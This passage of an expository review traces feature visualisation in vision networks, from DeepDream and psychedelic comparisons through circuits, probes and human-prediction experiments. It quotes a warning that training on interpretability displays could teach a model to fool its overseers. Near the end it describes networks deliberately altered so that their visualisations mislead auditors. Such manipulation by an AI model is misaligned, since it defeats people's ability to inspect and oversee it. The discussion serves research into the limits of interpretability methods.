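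These are reports from memory by people who chose to join the discussion, and they concern how the pictures look. The third user makes a claim about causes, but a resemblance cannot establish a cause. A photographic filter, for example, could also produce rainbow fringes.

### The Hallucination Machine

Researchers at the University of Sussex tested the comparison. Suzuki, Roseboom and colleagues (2017), in *A Deep-Dream Virtual Reality Platform for Studying Altered Perceptual Phenomenology*, wanted to separate the visual effects of psychedelic drugs from their other effects on the body. They filmed the university's campus with a panoramic camera, ran a modified version of DeepDream on every frame, and showed the film in a virtual reality headset that let viewers look around by turning their heads. The researchers called this the Hallucination Machine.

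Running DeepDream separately on each frame would make the patterns flicker. The researchers therefore carried some of the added detail from each frame into the next, using a blending ratio of 0.9 where the scene was moving and 0.1 where it was still. They chose a fairly high layer, which filled the campus with animal-like shapes.

In the first experiment, 12 people watched both the altered film and the original. Each film lasted three minutes and played twice. After each one, they answered 17 questions about their experience by marking a point on a scale. The questions came from an earlier study in which 15 volunteers were injected with psilocybin, the active ingredient of "magic mushrooms". That study provided comparable answers to 14 of them.

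Suzuki and colleagues compared the answers using *Bayes factors*. A Bayes factor measures how much better the data fit the assumption of a difference than the assumption of no difference. They counted a value above 3 as evidence of a difference and a value below 1/3 as evidence that there was none. Anything in between is inconclusive. Some of the results were:

| Question about | Altered film against original film | Altered film against psilocybin |
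|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 28.1 | 3.40 |
| Seeing patterns | 389,022 | 2.55 |
| Strangeness | 1,721 | 2.99 |
| Vividness | 122 | 0.44 |
| Sense of space | 1,057 | 0.44 |
| Sense of time | 0.39 | 0.46 |

Viewers' answers differed between the altered film and the original on ten of the 17 questions, and on seven of them by a stricter conventional test. Suzuki and colleagues concluded that the changes were "broadly similar" to those caused by psilocybin.

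The first finding is solid but not very surprising, because almost any bizarre film would seem stranger than a plain view of a campus. A better control would have been a film distorted in some other way, such as with swirling colours. The second finding is weaker than it sounds. In one of the 14 comparisons with psilocybin, the film was less intense than the drug. The other 13 were inconclusive, and none met the researchers' threshold for evidence of no difference. The groups had only 12 and 15 people, so the experiment could easily have missed real differences, and no one tried both the film and the drug.

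The second experiment tested people's sense of time, which people on psychedelic drugs often say is distorted. Another 22 people heard tones while watching the films, and after each tone held down a mouse button for what they judged to be one, two or four seconds, depending on its pitch. The researchers excluded one person who got the intervals the wrong way round. The others held the button for about as long whichever film they were watching, with a Bayes factor of 0.19, which counts as evidence of no difference. The altered film also did not change their ratings of how fast time was passing, but while watching it they felt less as if they were "really there" and less focused on the task.

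The films reproduced some of the strangeness of a drug experience but not the distorted sense of time, which is one of its best-known effects. Suzuki and colleagues inferred that hallucination-like images are not enough to distort the sense of time, so this effect of the drugs may have some other cause. The inference is reasonable for three-minute films, but a drug experience lasts far longer and involves much more than vision.

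They also offered an explanation for the visual likeness. In *predictive processing* theories, the brain combines signals from the eyes with expectations about what is there, and a person hallucinates when the expectations become too strong. They suggested that DeepDream similarly imposes a network's learned patterns on a photograph. Lower layers would correspond to hallucinations of geometric shapes, and higher layers to those of faces and objects. They called the parallel functional, "though not computational". The experiments didn't test this explanation, since the participants only rated how the film seemed to them and saw only the version made from the higher layer.

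### Art, and what Mordvintsev has said since

The June post ends with the question of whether neural networks could become a tool for artists, or even "shed a little light on the roots of the creative process". Some critics later treated the network as more than a tool. Tenti (2023), in *DeepDream Aesthetics*, argues that DeepDream is an example of non-human imagination with its own visual style. The style is recognisable, but it depends heavily on people's decisions, from ImageNet's dog breeds to the choice of layer, and Klingemann changed it by changing the training images. Bailey thought the early pictures belonged in a museum and compared them to the pointillism of Georges Seurat, who said he saw only science in his paintings where others saw poetry.

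Mordvintsev told Bailey that DeepDream "all started as research for me", but he now considered himself an artist, working as a duo with his wife, Iana. He was less satisfied with the research. In 2015 he had stayed out of the public discussion to try to understand how the procedure worked, but three years later he could not say that he understood it.

Alexander Mordvintsev won a Swiss AI Award in 2025 and gave a talk at the ceremony called "Deep Dream Decade: Celebrating 10 Years of Neural Hallucinations" (Kate Vass Galerie, *Alexander Mordvintsev wins the Swiss AI Award 2025*, 2025). *Karl Sims & Alexander Mordvintsev on Merging Technology and Biology* (Bauman, 2025) records his conversation that November with Sims, who had used simulated evolution to make pictures and virtual creatures in the 1990s. When Bauman called DeepDream critical to the popularisation of deep learning, Mordvintsev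 replied that this overstated its impact. He said that computer vision researchers had been experimenting with such networks for a couple of years, and that his own contribution, putting proven methods into a form the public could use, was "quite small". Sims disagreed, saying that even a small step can matter a great deal when others build on it.

Mordvintsev's description matches the published record better than Miller's does, although it omits the one new element, which is that the photograph determines the target. Mordvintsev also told Bauman that the story of neural networks is mostly about things designed for one purpose doing something unexpected. This remark fits the super-resolution account better than Miller's, but because he made it ten years later, it can't confirm what he was trying to do that night.

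Mordvintsev said that Sims's work had influenced what he did after DeepDream, though it had not inspired DeepDream itself. He credited Sims with pioneering the functions from position to colour that Nguyen and colleagues later evolved to fool classifiers. Mordvintsev adjusted the settings of such a function, instead of the pixels, to raise the activation of a hidden feature in a trained network. The function acted as a regulariser, and he found that it gave sharp, richly structured pictures.

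## How the aims changed after 2015

Academic researchers used a method similar to Mordvintsev's, which adjusted an image-making function instead of the pixels. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) searched for images using a second neural network that had learned from photographs how to make realistic ones. The results were more lifelike than earlier class images, but the researchers mainly wanted to find out what each unit detects, as neuroscientists do with brain cells.

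### Searching with an image generator

Neuroscientists had found cells in people's brains that respond to one person, such as the actress Halle Berry. One cell responded to photographs of her face, pictures of her in costume and her printed name. They found these cells by showing people many images while recording from the brain, and researchers can do the same with a network. But Nguyen and colleagues pointed out that this requires images like the ones used in training, which may be unknown. Also, if a unit in the network responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass, the photograph doesn't show whether the unit is responding to the mower or the grass.

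Their generator was a successor to the network with which Dosovitskiy and Brox had turned activations back into images. It had learned to rebuild photographs from a *code*, the 4,096 activations of the first fully connected layer in a close copy of AlexNet. During training, it had to match each photograph's pixels and activations, and also to make images that another network could not tell from real ones. Nguyen and colleagues fixed its weights and searched for the code y that maximises

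h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

Here G(y) is the image the generator makes from the code y, and h is the activation of the unit under study. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the unit down to the pixels, as before, and then through the generator to the code. A small penalty (λ = 0.005) and a limit on each number in the code kept it close to the codes that photographs produce.

The search can find only images that the generator can draw. Suppose a generator can draw only two-pixel images in which both pixels are equal. For a unit with weights (3, 4), the best such image of norm 1 is (0.71, 0.71), which gives an activation of 4.95, close to the 5 that an unrestricted search would reach. For a unit with weights (4, −3), the best image is the same, but its activation is only 0.71, while an unrestricted search would again reach 5. The two units get identical pictures, and only the activations show that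 the picture is close to the best possible for the first unit and far from it for the second.

### Whether the generator supplies the objects

Many of the new class images showed a single whole object, such as a table lamp with its shade and base. Nguyen and colleagues took this as evidence that classifiers learn how the parts of an object fit together, which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had doubted in 2014. But the generator had learned from whole photographs, so the structure might have come from the generator rather than the classifier.

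To test this, they trained three new classifiers on 2,000 classes each, half made up of ordinary ImageNet photographs and half of altered ones. For the first classifier they cut the photographs into quarters and reassembled them in random order, for the second they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred them. The same generator then produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail for the altered classes, but not for the ordinary ones.

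This is strong evidence that the layout, colour and sharpness of the images reflect what the classifier learned, but it does not establish where particular contents come from. The image for "lawn mower" included grass, which Nguyen and colleagues took as a sign that the unit responds to grass. However, if mowers nearly always appeared on lawns in the generator's training images, it might produce grass with them anyway. Removing the grass and measuring the unit's activation again would help to decide between these explanations.

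Other class images still showed only fragments, such as patches of fur for a breed of dog. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the training photographs were the cause. Only 2% of the "school bus" photographs showed the whole object in a standard view, compared with 31% for "table lamp". For five classes with few standard views, they moved those views into new classes and retrained the network. The images for the new classes showed an entire bus with wheels and windows, and a terrier standing up. So fragments in a class image do not always mean that the search has failed.

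Researchers also used the method to check what networks had learned. Early in training, the images for "swimming trunks" showed people against blue ocean, and the trunks themselves emerged only gradually. In another experiment, synthetic videos made for a network that classifies human activities had frames that did not follow smoothly from one another. Shuffling the frames of a real video hardly changed the network's answer, so the answer was largely independent of the order of events. The shuffling test is much more convincing evidence of this than the synthetic videos alone.

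### Units that respond to several kinds of image

Like the Halle Berry cell, a unit may respond to images that look nothing alike. A "grocery store" unit should respond both to rows of vegetables and to a shopfront seen from the car park. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, argued that a search from noise mixes such *facets* together, because different areas of the image develop towards different ones. They separated the facets by choosing the starting images:

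1. Take the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class and record their activations in a late layer.
2. Reduce each list of activations to two numbers, so that similar photographs lie close together on a map.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, and start activation maximisation from this blurry average.

For "bell pepper", the method produced red, yellow and green peppers, singly and in groups. For "movie theater", it produced rows of seats and the outside of the building at night. The method has obvious limits. The researchers chose the number ten by hand, and the averages bring information from real photographs into the search. The starting image also did not always determine the outcome. For one hidden unit, searches that started from a white photocopier and from a truck both ended in something like a yellow dog.

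The search sometimes showed what the network associated with a class, as with the arms on Google's dumbbells. When Nguyen and colleagues started from a photograph of a fish and raised the score for "fishing reel", the search added more fish instead of reels, which suggests that the network had learned to associate fish with that class.

They also applied the method to hidden units, using the 1,000 validation images that activated each unit most. Units in the first two layers had no noticeable facets, but units in higher layers had increasingly varied ones. Visualisations of one unit seemed to combine a turtle with a scuba diver, and its top photographs also included whales and sharks. The unit might represent the general concept of "something underwater", or it might respond to several unrelated things. Two other visualisation methods did not show which explanation was correct.

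### Separating causes from what accompanies them

In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert based their case for synthesising images on the argument that an object, such as a branch beside a bird, will appear only if it raises the unit's activation. This assumes that only the unit's activation determines what appears in the image. A learned generator breaks this assumption because it can add associated objects itself, such as grass under a lawn mower. In a 2018 article, Google researchers explained that they had checked units without a generator so that the images' content was "causally linked to the neuron firing". Hand-made regularisers weaken the argument less because they contain no information about particular objects. Later experiments tested whether features found this way also matter when the unit responds to ordinary photographs, since they may not.

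The article also introduced a simpler way to find a unit's facets. The program makes several images at once, and a *diversity term* pushes them apart. For each image it computes a table whose entry for feature maps i and j is

Gᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ(p) aⱼ(p)

where aᵢ(p) is the activation of map i at position p and the sum covers all positions. An entry is large when two maps are active in the same places. The program then subtracts the cosine similarity between the images' tables from the quantity it is maximising.

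For example, a layer might have two maps and two positions. In image A, both maps have an activation of 2 on the left and 0 on the right, so all four entries in the table are 4. In image B, one map has an activation of 2 only on the left and the other only on the right, so the entries are 4, 0, 0 and 4. The similarity between the two tables is 0.71, so the program treats the images as partly different. In image C, both maps have an activation of 2 only on the right. All four entries are 4 again and the similarity with A is 1, so moving a pattern to another place does not count as diversity.

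One unit's ordinary picture suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads, including the eyes. Some of the pictures generated to differ from one another had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mostly to fur. Dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with a texture and colour like dog fur. But making the pictures differ can also add irrelevant details, so the researchers recommended checking guesses against real photographs. In 2026, Zhou, Luo and colleagues proposed drawing many samples from a distribution, also to show more of what a feature responds to.

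One unit responded to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concluded that single units are not necessarily the right parts of a network to study. They also made images for *directions*, which are weighted combinations of the units in a layer. Adding a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit produced an image of a black-and-white mosaic. Random directions often seemed interpretable, though less often than single units.

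### Reducing fine-grained noise

To reduce noise, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used random changes to the image and a different way of measuring steps, rather than a learned generator or a penalty on fine detail. Like DeepDream, their program shifts the image at random before each step, but it also rescales it by up to 5% and rotates it by up to 5 degrees.

The program also describes the image as a sum of waves and adjusts the strength of each wave instead of each pixel. It scales the waves so that coarse and fine ones start on an equal footing. Suppose that a coarse wave is typically ten times as strong as a fine one in photographs. The program then writes the image as

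10u × coarse wave + v × fine wave

and changes u and v. If the activation rises equally fast with the strength of either wave, the gradient for u is ten times the gradient for v. Each change in u also adds ten times as much of its wave to the image. One step therefore adds 100 times as much of the coarse wave. The fine wave can still grow if the gradient keeps favouring it, so the method slows noise down without forbidding it.

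The researchers thought the pictures looked much better this way, though they admitted it was hard to compare them fairly. They also wrote that feature visualisation by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" and that people would need to combine it with other tools.

### Lucid and the auditing of decisions

The code behind the 2017 article became Lucid, a visualisation library. When Google announced its release in March 2018, it also published notebooks that ran with one click and no installation. Lucid could still make DeepDream pictures, but the notebooks let readers reproduce research figures.

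The release accompanied *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018). In that paper, Google researchers including Olah, Mordvintsev and Arvind Satyanarayan used synthetic images as labels for units. Their *semantic dictionary* takes the activations at one position in a photograph and shows the synthetic image for each active unit, strongest first. A viewer sees a floppy ear and a snout instead of a list of unit numbers. The researchers preferred pictures to words because GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear units, which seem to respond to slightly different lengths and degrees of droop.

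They then estimated how much each unit contributed to the answer by multiplying its activation by how fast the class score would rise as that activation increased. A floppy-ear unit with an activation of 3 and a rate of 2 contributes about 6 to the score for "Labrador retriever", while a background unit with an activation of 10 and a rate of 0.1 contributes only 1. This helps in cases like Zeiler and Fergus's photograph of a car, where the strongest feature map responded to text but the classifier relied on the wheel. The estimate is rough because it treats the rest of the network as a weighted sum.

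The researchers wrote that it would take "hours of human auditing" to understand all the feature maps that had a small effect on one of the network's answers. They therefore grouped units that were active together, so that a person could view a whole layer at once.

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" (2018) gave safety as a reason for the research, which the June 2015 post had not done. People can train a network by giving feedback on its decisions, but they may miss a subtle bias or a flaw that causes no visible problem during training. The researchers suggested that people could use displays of a network's internal workings to give feedback on how it reaches its decisions, and so train it to decide "for the right reasons". They warned that such training would also reward a network for looking right in the display, and that "this may lead to the model fooling us". They hoped that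 interpretability would enable "meaningful human oversight" and help people build safe and aligned AI systems. The article demonstrated the displays on example photographs but did not train a network with them.

### Reading the weights between units

By 2020, Olah was leading similar work at OpenAI. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, compared the existing pictures to the first views through a microscope and proposed to study individual units as closely as biologists study cells. They started with units in GoogLeNet that seemed to detect curves at different angles, and offered seven kinds of evidence:

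| Evidence | What Olah and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | Maximising a unit's activation reliably produced curves |
| Dataset examples | The photographs that activated a unit most had curves at the expected angle |
| Drawn test images | Units responded near one angle, and not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners |
| Rotated photographs | As a photograph turned, one unit's response faded and the next unit's began |
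| Incoming weights | The weights formed a recognisable method for detecting curves |
| Outgoing weights | Later units used the curve units to detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces |
| Handmade weights | Units with weights set by hand behaved much like the originals |

The synthetic images come first in the list because they show that curves cause the response, but they do not show what else might cause it. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that even all seven items together could not rule out a rare second trigger. The case for curves is still far stronger than any earlier case based on pictures alone. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studied such units in several vision models. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) used GoogLeNet's weights to work out how the units detect curves, then rebuilt the method as an artificial network.

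Once pictures and other tests have shown which features a kernel's input channels detect, people can also interpret its weights in terms of those features, even in deeper layers. For example, the positive weights between an early curve unit and a later one at the same angle lie along a curve, so the later unit responds when the early one detects short pieces of curve in the right places. Olah and colleagues called such a group of connected units a *circuit*.

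Another circuit detects dogs' heads facing left and right in two separate pathways that inhibit each other and then combine. A third contains a unit that detects cars from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no unit that detects only cars, and spreads the information over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues suggested that this lets a network store more features than it has units. Sharing units in this way also makes circuits much harder to read. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relationships.

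*Zoom In* argued that circuits make interpretability more like a natural science, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. A post of the same name on GreaterWrong, a site where AI safety researchers discuss such work, welcomed the article for this reason and described it as transparency research with concrete, testable claims that people might build a field on.

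### Sparse features and concept directions

Researchers can separate mixed meanings with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of features, with only a few active at a time, and then rebuilds the activations from them. Ideally, a unit that responds to both cats and cars would contribute to separate cat and car features. Researchers can then use activation maximisation on a feature just as they would on a unit.

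In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) visualised features in ResNet-18, a convolutional network, after further training it on a small set of ImageNet classes. The image for the "golf ball" feature began as noise, developed round shapes and ended with the texture of golf balls. Flovik had already matched features to classes by their average activations, so the image served as a check on that match. He then permanently changed the network's weights, shrinking each one according to how much the chosen feature contributed to its input. Suppressing the "church" feature reduced the network's accuracy on churches to nearly zero and had little effect on other classes. This result is better evidence that the network uses the feature than an image is.

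Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, used synthetic images to explain individual answers. For each of 1,000 photographs, they chose the six units or autoencoder features that contributed most to the classifier's answer and made an image that activated them together. They then counted how often the classifier gave this image the same label as the photograph:

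| Classifier | Images made for units | Images made for autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| ResNet-50 trained without labels | 79% | 48% |
| Vision transformer | 11% | 99% |
| Vision transformer trained without labels | 8% | 89% |

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and combines information from all of them in every layer. Yamauchi and colleagues think its single units gave poor results because it mixes features across units. The test should be fairly easy to pass, because the chosen units or features are those that raise the score for the original label, so the failure of the transformer's units is more striking than the success of its autoencoder features. On the convolutional networks, the autoencoder made the results worse.

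In a final step, the researchers matched the synthetic images to short phrases. For a photograph of a cat, their method produced "whisker spots", while an older method produced "cushions". Their main comparison scored the phrases against their own synthetic images, which favours their method.

A researcher can also choose a concept and look for its direction, instead of using an autoencoder to find features. The usual method is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that separates the activations for images with and without, say, a car. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested whether accurate probes detect their concepts. They trained probes for 148 concepts in ResNet-50, which averaged 81% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. For each concept, they then trained a second probe, using as positive examples only images that lacked the concept but that the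 first probe had classified as containing it. These second probes still averaged 74%, although their training data included no positive examples that contained the concept.

High accuracy therefore does not show that a probe detects cars rather than things that often appear near cars. The synthetic image for the ordinary "car" probe contained road and vegetation, which became much less prominent when Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues removed the part of the probe's direction shared with the second probe. The comparison resembles Google's check on dumbbells, but here the accuracy figures give independent evidence of the problem. A different kind of map showed that some "building" probes responded to the upper corners of photographs, perhaps as a sign of sky, which the synthetic images had not revealed.

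### Comparing architectures by eye

Zeiler and Fergus used pictures in 2013 to find and repair faults in a network's design. In 2016, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune still gave improving architectures as a reason for visualisation, but later work put much less weight on this aim. The 2017 article and the main studies of circuits examined GoogLeNet without changing its design.

The generator experiments suggest some reasons not to judge a classifier by its pictures. The generator produced its best pictures for classifiers with the design it had been trained on, and worse ones for GoogLeNet and ResNet. A poor picture could therefore reflect a mismatch with the generator instead of a fault in the classifier. Picture quality also tended to rise with a network's accuracy during early training, but accuracy is easy to measure directly.

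*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still compares architectures by eye, but to describe them rather than improve them. It applies the same procedure to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. The paper attributes the many repeated objects in MobileNet's class images to a reliance on local features, and the transformer's more diffuse images to the way it combines information from the whole picture. These explanations are plausible but untested. The transformer's images may also be more diffuse because the procedure was developed on GoogLeNet and suits convolutional networks better.

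### Images for the human visual cortex

The comparison with brains has lasted better. Olah and colleagues found similar curve detectors in four vision networks, and noted that neuroscientists believe brains contain them too. They described the evidence that different networks learn the same features as anecdotal. They hoped that researchers might one day use an artificial network to predict a feature that neuroscientists had not yet looked for. Some neuroscientists suggested that the units that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture might be such a feature.

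Researchers have also used activation maximisation to study brains. They can't run backpropagation through a brain, so they first train a model to predict its responses. Pouya Bashivan and others did this in 2019 for an area of the visual cortex in macaques. Shinkle and Lescroart extended the approach to people in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025), using fMRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity.

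They started from brain recordings of people watching film clips. They ran the clips through Inception V3, a successor to GoogLeNet, and reduced its activations to about 78,000 numbers per frame. For each *voxel*, a small block of brain tissue, they fitted a weighted sum of these numbers to predict its response. A voxel in this model works like an extra unit on top of the network, so they could use the methods of the 2017 article to search for the image that produced the highest predicted response.

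The images broadly matched what neuroscientists already knew. Those for voxels in an early visual area showed patches of strong contrast in the expected part of the image, and those for voxels in face-selective areas showed eyes and mouths. Images for some voxels outside the established regions showed shapes like upright bodies. Shinkle and Lescroart said an experiment would be needed to confirm these findings.

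They then made images for five whole regions and showed them to two people in the scanner. In both people, four of the five regions responded more strongly to their own images than to those made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant for the body, face and scene regions in one person, but only for the face region in the other. They also made images from the average predictions for four people and showed them to four others. The early visual, body and face regions responded significantly more to their own images, while the scene region's difference was smaller and not significant.

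The scanner results are better evidence than the images' resemblance to faces and bodies, because the regions could have failed to respond as predicted. But these comparisons involved only synthetic images, so they do not show whether an image made for the face region activates it more than an ordinary photograph of a face would.

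## Experiments and proofs on whether the images explain the network

Most of the researchers who made these images also judged them, by eye. An early doubt about this practice came in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, where Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) questioned whether single units were worth looking at. The paper is famous for the imperceptible changes that make a network mislabel a photograph, but it begins with this question. Two of its co-authors had helped to establish the practice. Dumitru Erhan had named activation maximisation, and Rob Fergus had worked on the deconvnet pictures. Later researchers tested the images with labelled concepts, volunteers and proofs.

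### Single units and random directions

Szegedy and colleagues searched real images that the network had not seen in training for the ones that most activated a chosen unit. They then did the same for a random direction, whose value is the sum of the layer's activations, each multiplied by a random weight. If the activations are (4, 1, 2) and the weights are (0.6, −0.8, 0), the value is 2.4 − 0.8 = 1.6.

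In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one unit were zeros, fives and sixes, which share a round lower stroke. The top images for one random direction were nearly all fives. In AlexNet, the top photographs for random directions also seemed to have as much in common as those for single units. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's activations as a whole rather than in its separate units.

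If Szegedy and colleagues were right, it makes little sense to interpret a network unit by unit. Even if unit 17 responds to round strokes, there is no reason to think it functions as a separate part of the network when a random mixture of units gives an equally tidy set of images. The evidence was thin, though. Szegedy and colleagues printed a few rows of images and judged them by eye, and digits come in only ten kinds, so almost any rule for picking extreme images will pick similar shapes.

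Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a count. They combined several collections of images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel, and a program had added colour names. They then scored each unit as follows:

1. Find the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images.
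2. Mark the regions of each image where the unit exceeds this level.
3. Compare these regions with the ones labelled "lamp", say, by dividing the area that both cover by the area that at least one covers.

They called a unit a detector for a concept if the score was above 0.04. This is a low threshold. If the unit's regions and the lamps each cover 100 pixels, an overlap of eight pixels is enough, because 8/192 is about 0.042. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

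To test the claim about random directions, they *rotated* the activations of a layer, which means replacing them with an equal number of mixtures at right angles to one another. In a layer with two units, one for dogs and one for cars, a rotation by 45 degrees gives:

| Photograph | Dog unit | Car unit | First mixture | Second mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 0 | 2.8 | −2.8 |
| Car | 0 | 4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

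The first mixture no longer separates dogs from cars, but the rotation loses no information. The next layer can undo it, so the network can still give every photograph the same label as before.

Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on Places. This reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%. The number should have stayed about the same if random directions were as meaningful as units. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the work, reports a significant fall in a second network. For most concepts, the best single unit also matched the labelled regions better than the best mixture of units.

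This is much stronger evidence than a few rows of images because it covers a whole layer and leaves the network's output unchanged. Its main limit is that a unit scores badly if it detects something for which there is no label. Bau and colleagues asked human raters to check the automatic labels for units that people had already managed to describe. In the fifth layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of those written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. So the method misses a good deal, but that would explain the 80% fall only if it missed far more after the rotation than before.

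Training may favour single units because a ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes the units different from other directions in the layer. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal version of this argument, but also reports that units are not the best directions. Many units respond to several unrelated things, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives this as one of the main reasons for preferring directions to single units.

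Klindt and colleagues scored a direction by using a separate network to measure how similar its top five images are to one another. In an early layer of a ResNet-50, they grouped similar patterns of activation and took one direction from each group. These directions scored higher than the layer's 256 units. The researchers used an early layer because their score agreed less well with people's judgements in later layers.

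Szegedy and colleagues were right that a layer has meaningful directions besides its units, but probably wrong that a random direction is as meaningful as a unit. Sparse autoencoders depend on the same distinction, since they search for particular directions.

### What people can predict from the images

All these tests used real images, so they do not show whether synthetic ones help anyone to understand a unit. One way to find out is to ask people to predict what the unit will do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as

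P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

A group in Tübingen had already been running experiments of this kind for several years. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested synthetic images made by the method in Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's 2017 article. Participants saw images that strongly activated one of GoogLeNet's feature maps and others that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs also activated the map strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

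In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images. With no images to learn from, participants were close to chance, which is good evidence that the synthetic images are informative. But accuracy was 92% with photographs from the dataset, which Borowski and colleagues had included as a simple baseline. Participants therefore made more than twice as many mistakes with synthetic images, and their correct answers took about 3.7 seconds longer.

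Feature maps picked for their clear synthetic images gave only slightly better results than random ones, and the difference was not significant, so the gap did not come from unlucky choices of map. In a second experiment, with 23 people, experts did no better than lay people. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, they were right 65% of the time if it was synthetic and 73% of the time if it was a photograph.

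Matching a photograph to other photographs is easier than matching it to a synthetic image. But researchers face the same difficulty, because they make synthetic images to learn how a network responds to photographs.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had argued that synthetic images separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. The task with two photographs does not test this, because a participant can choose correctly by recognising the grass around a dog. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task to test it. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain 90 by 90 pixel square hiding part of the photograph. They placed one square where it gave the lowest activation and the other where it gave the highest. Participants had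 to pick the copy with the higher activation. Someone who knows which part of the photograph causes the response should be able to tell which square hides it.

The researchers recruited 323 crowd workers, and two of the researchers also did the task themselves. Chance was again 50%.

| Images that participants saw first | Accuracy of crowd workers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
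| Photographs, alone or mixed with synthetic images | 66–67% |

By the review's definition, the usefulness of the synthetic images was about seven percentage points. Photographs were just as useful, and showing both together, as researchers often recommend, did not help further. People could reach 60% without any of these aids because the answer can sometimes be guessed from the photographs being compared. For example, choosing the copy in which the main object is easier to see would be right about 63% of the time. The two researchers scored only one to six points higher than the crowd, so carelessness does not explain the low scores.

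This is the most direct test of the causal argument, and synthetic images showed no advantage over photographs. The result is not conclusive because, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge, a square of fixed size often cannot cover exactly the part of the image that matters. Participants also tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects, so some trials may have been hard however well they understood the unit.

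### Whether newer networks are easier to interpret

Both experiments used GoogLeNet, a network from 2014. Larger networks might be easier to interpret, perhaps because they have enough units to represent each feature with a separate one. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the choice between two photographs for 767 units in nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

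With dataset examples, accuracy was about 80% for every network, where chance was 50%. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. The researchers tested synthetic images on every network except the vision transformers, for which they found no generally accepted way to make such images. In each of these tests, synthetic images were less helpful than photographs. They were most helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, and clearly more helpful there than for an ordinary ResNet-50.

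The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks. The easy version uses the two photographs in ImageNet that activate the unit most and least. The harder version uses slightly less extreme photographs, so the "strong" one activates the unit more than about 99% of photographs do. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic images and also fell sharply with dataset examples.

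Zimmermann and colleagues checked that the activations tail off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, so the harder photographs probably do not produce a different kind of response. Their result supports Berkes and Wiskott's warning that the input that excites a unit most may be a poor description of it. A synthetic image may help people recognise the few photographs that excite a unit most, but be of little use for understanding the rest of its behaviour.

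Testing each of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in experiments like these would have cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore developed an automatic score that correlates well with the human results. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which tested five methods for describing units in words, kept the human raters but selected their images more carefully and combined their ratings so that fewer ratings were needed. Together, the two changes cut the estimated cost from $108,000 to $720.

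### Networks altered so that the images mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks that violate an assumption participants in these experiments could rely on, namely that an image shows something about its unit.

Geirhos and colleagues started with two units in GoogLeNet's last layer, one for feathers and one for donuts. They trained a small classifier to tell photographs from synthetic images, including the noisy images from which activation maximisation starts. A new unit then copied the feather unit whenever the input was a photograph and the donut unit whenever it was synthetic. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but activation maximisation produces an image of a donut. When they did this to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another version, the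 images showed the Mona Lisa.

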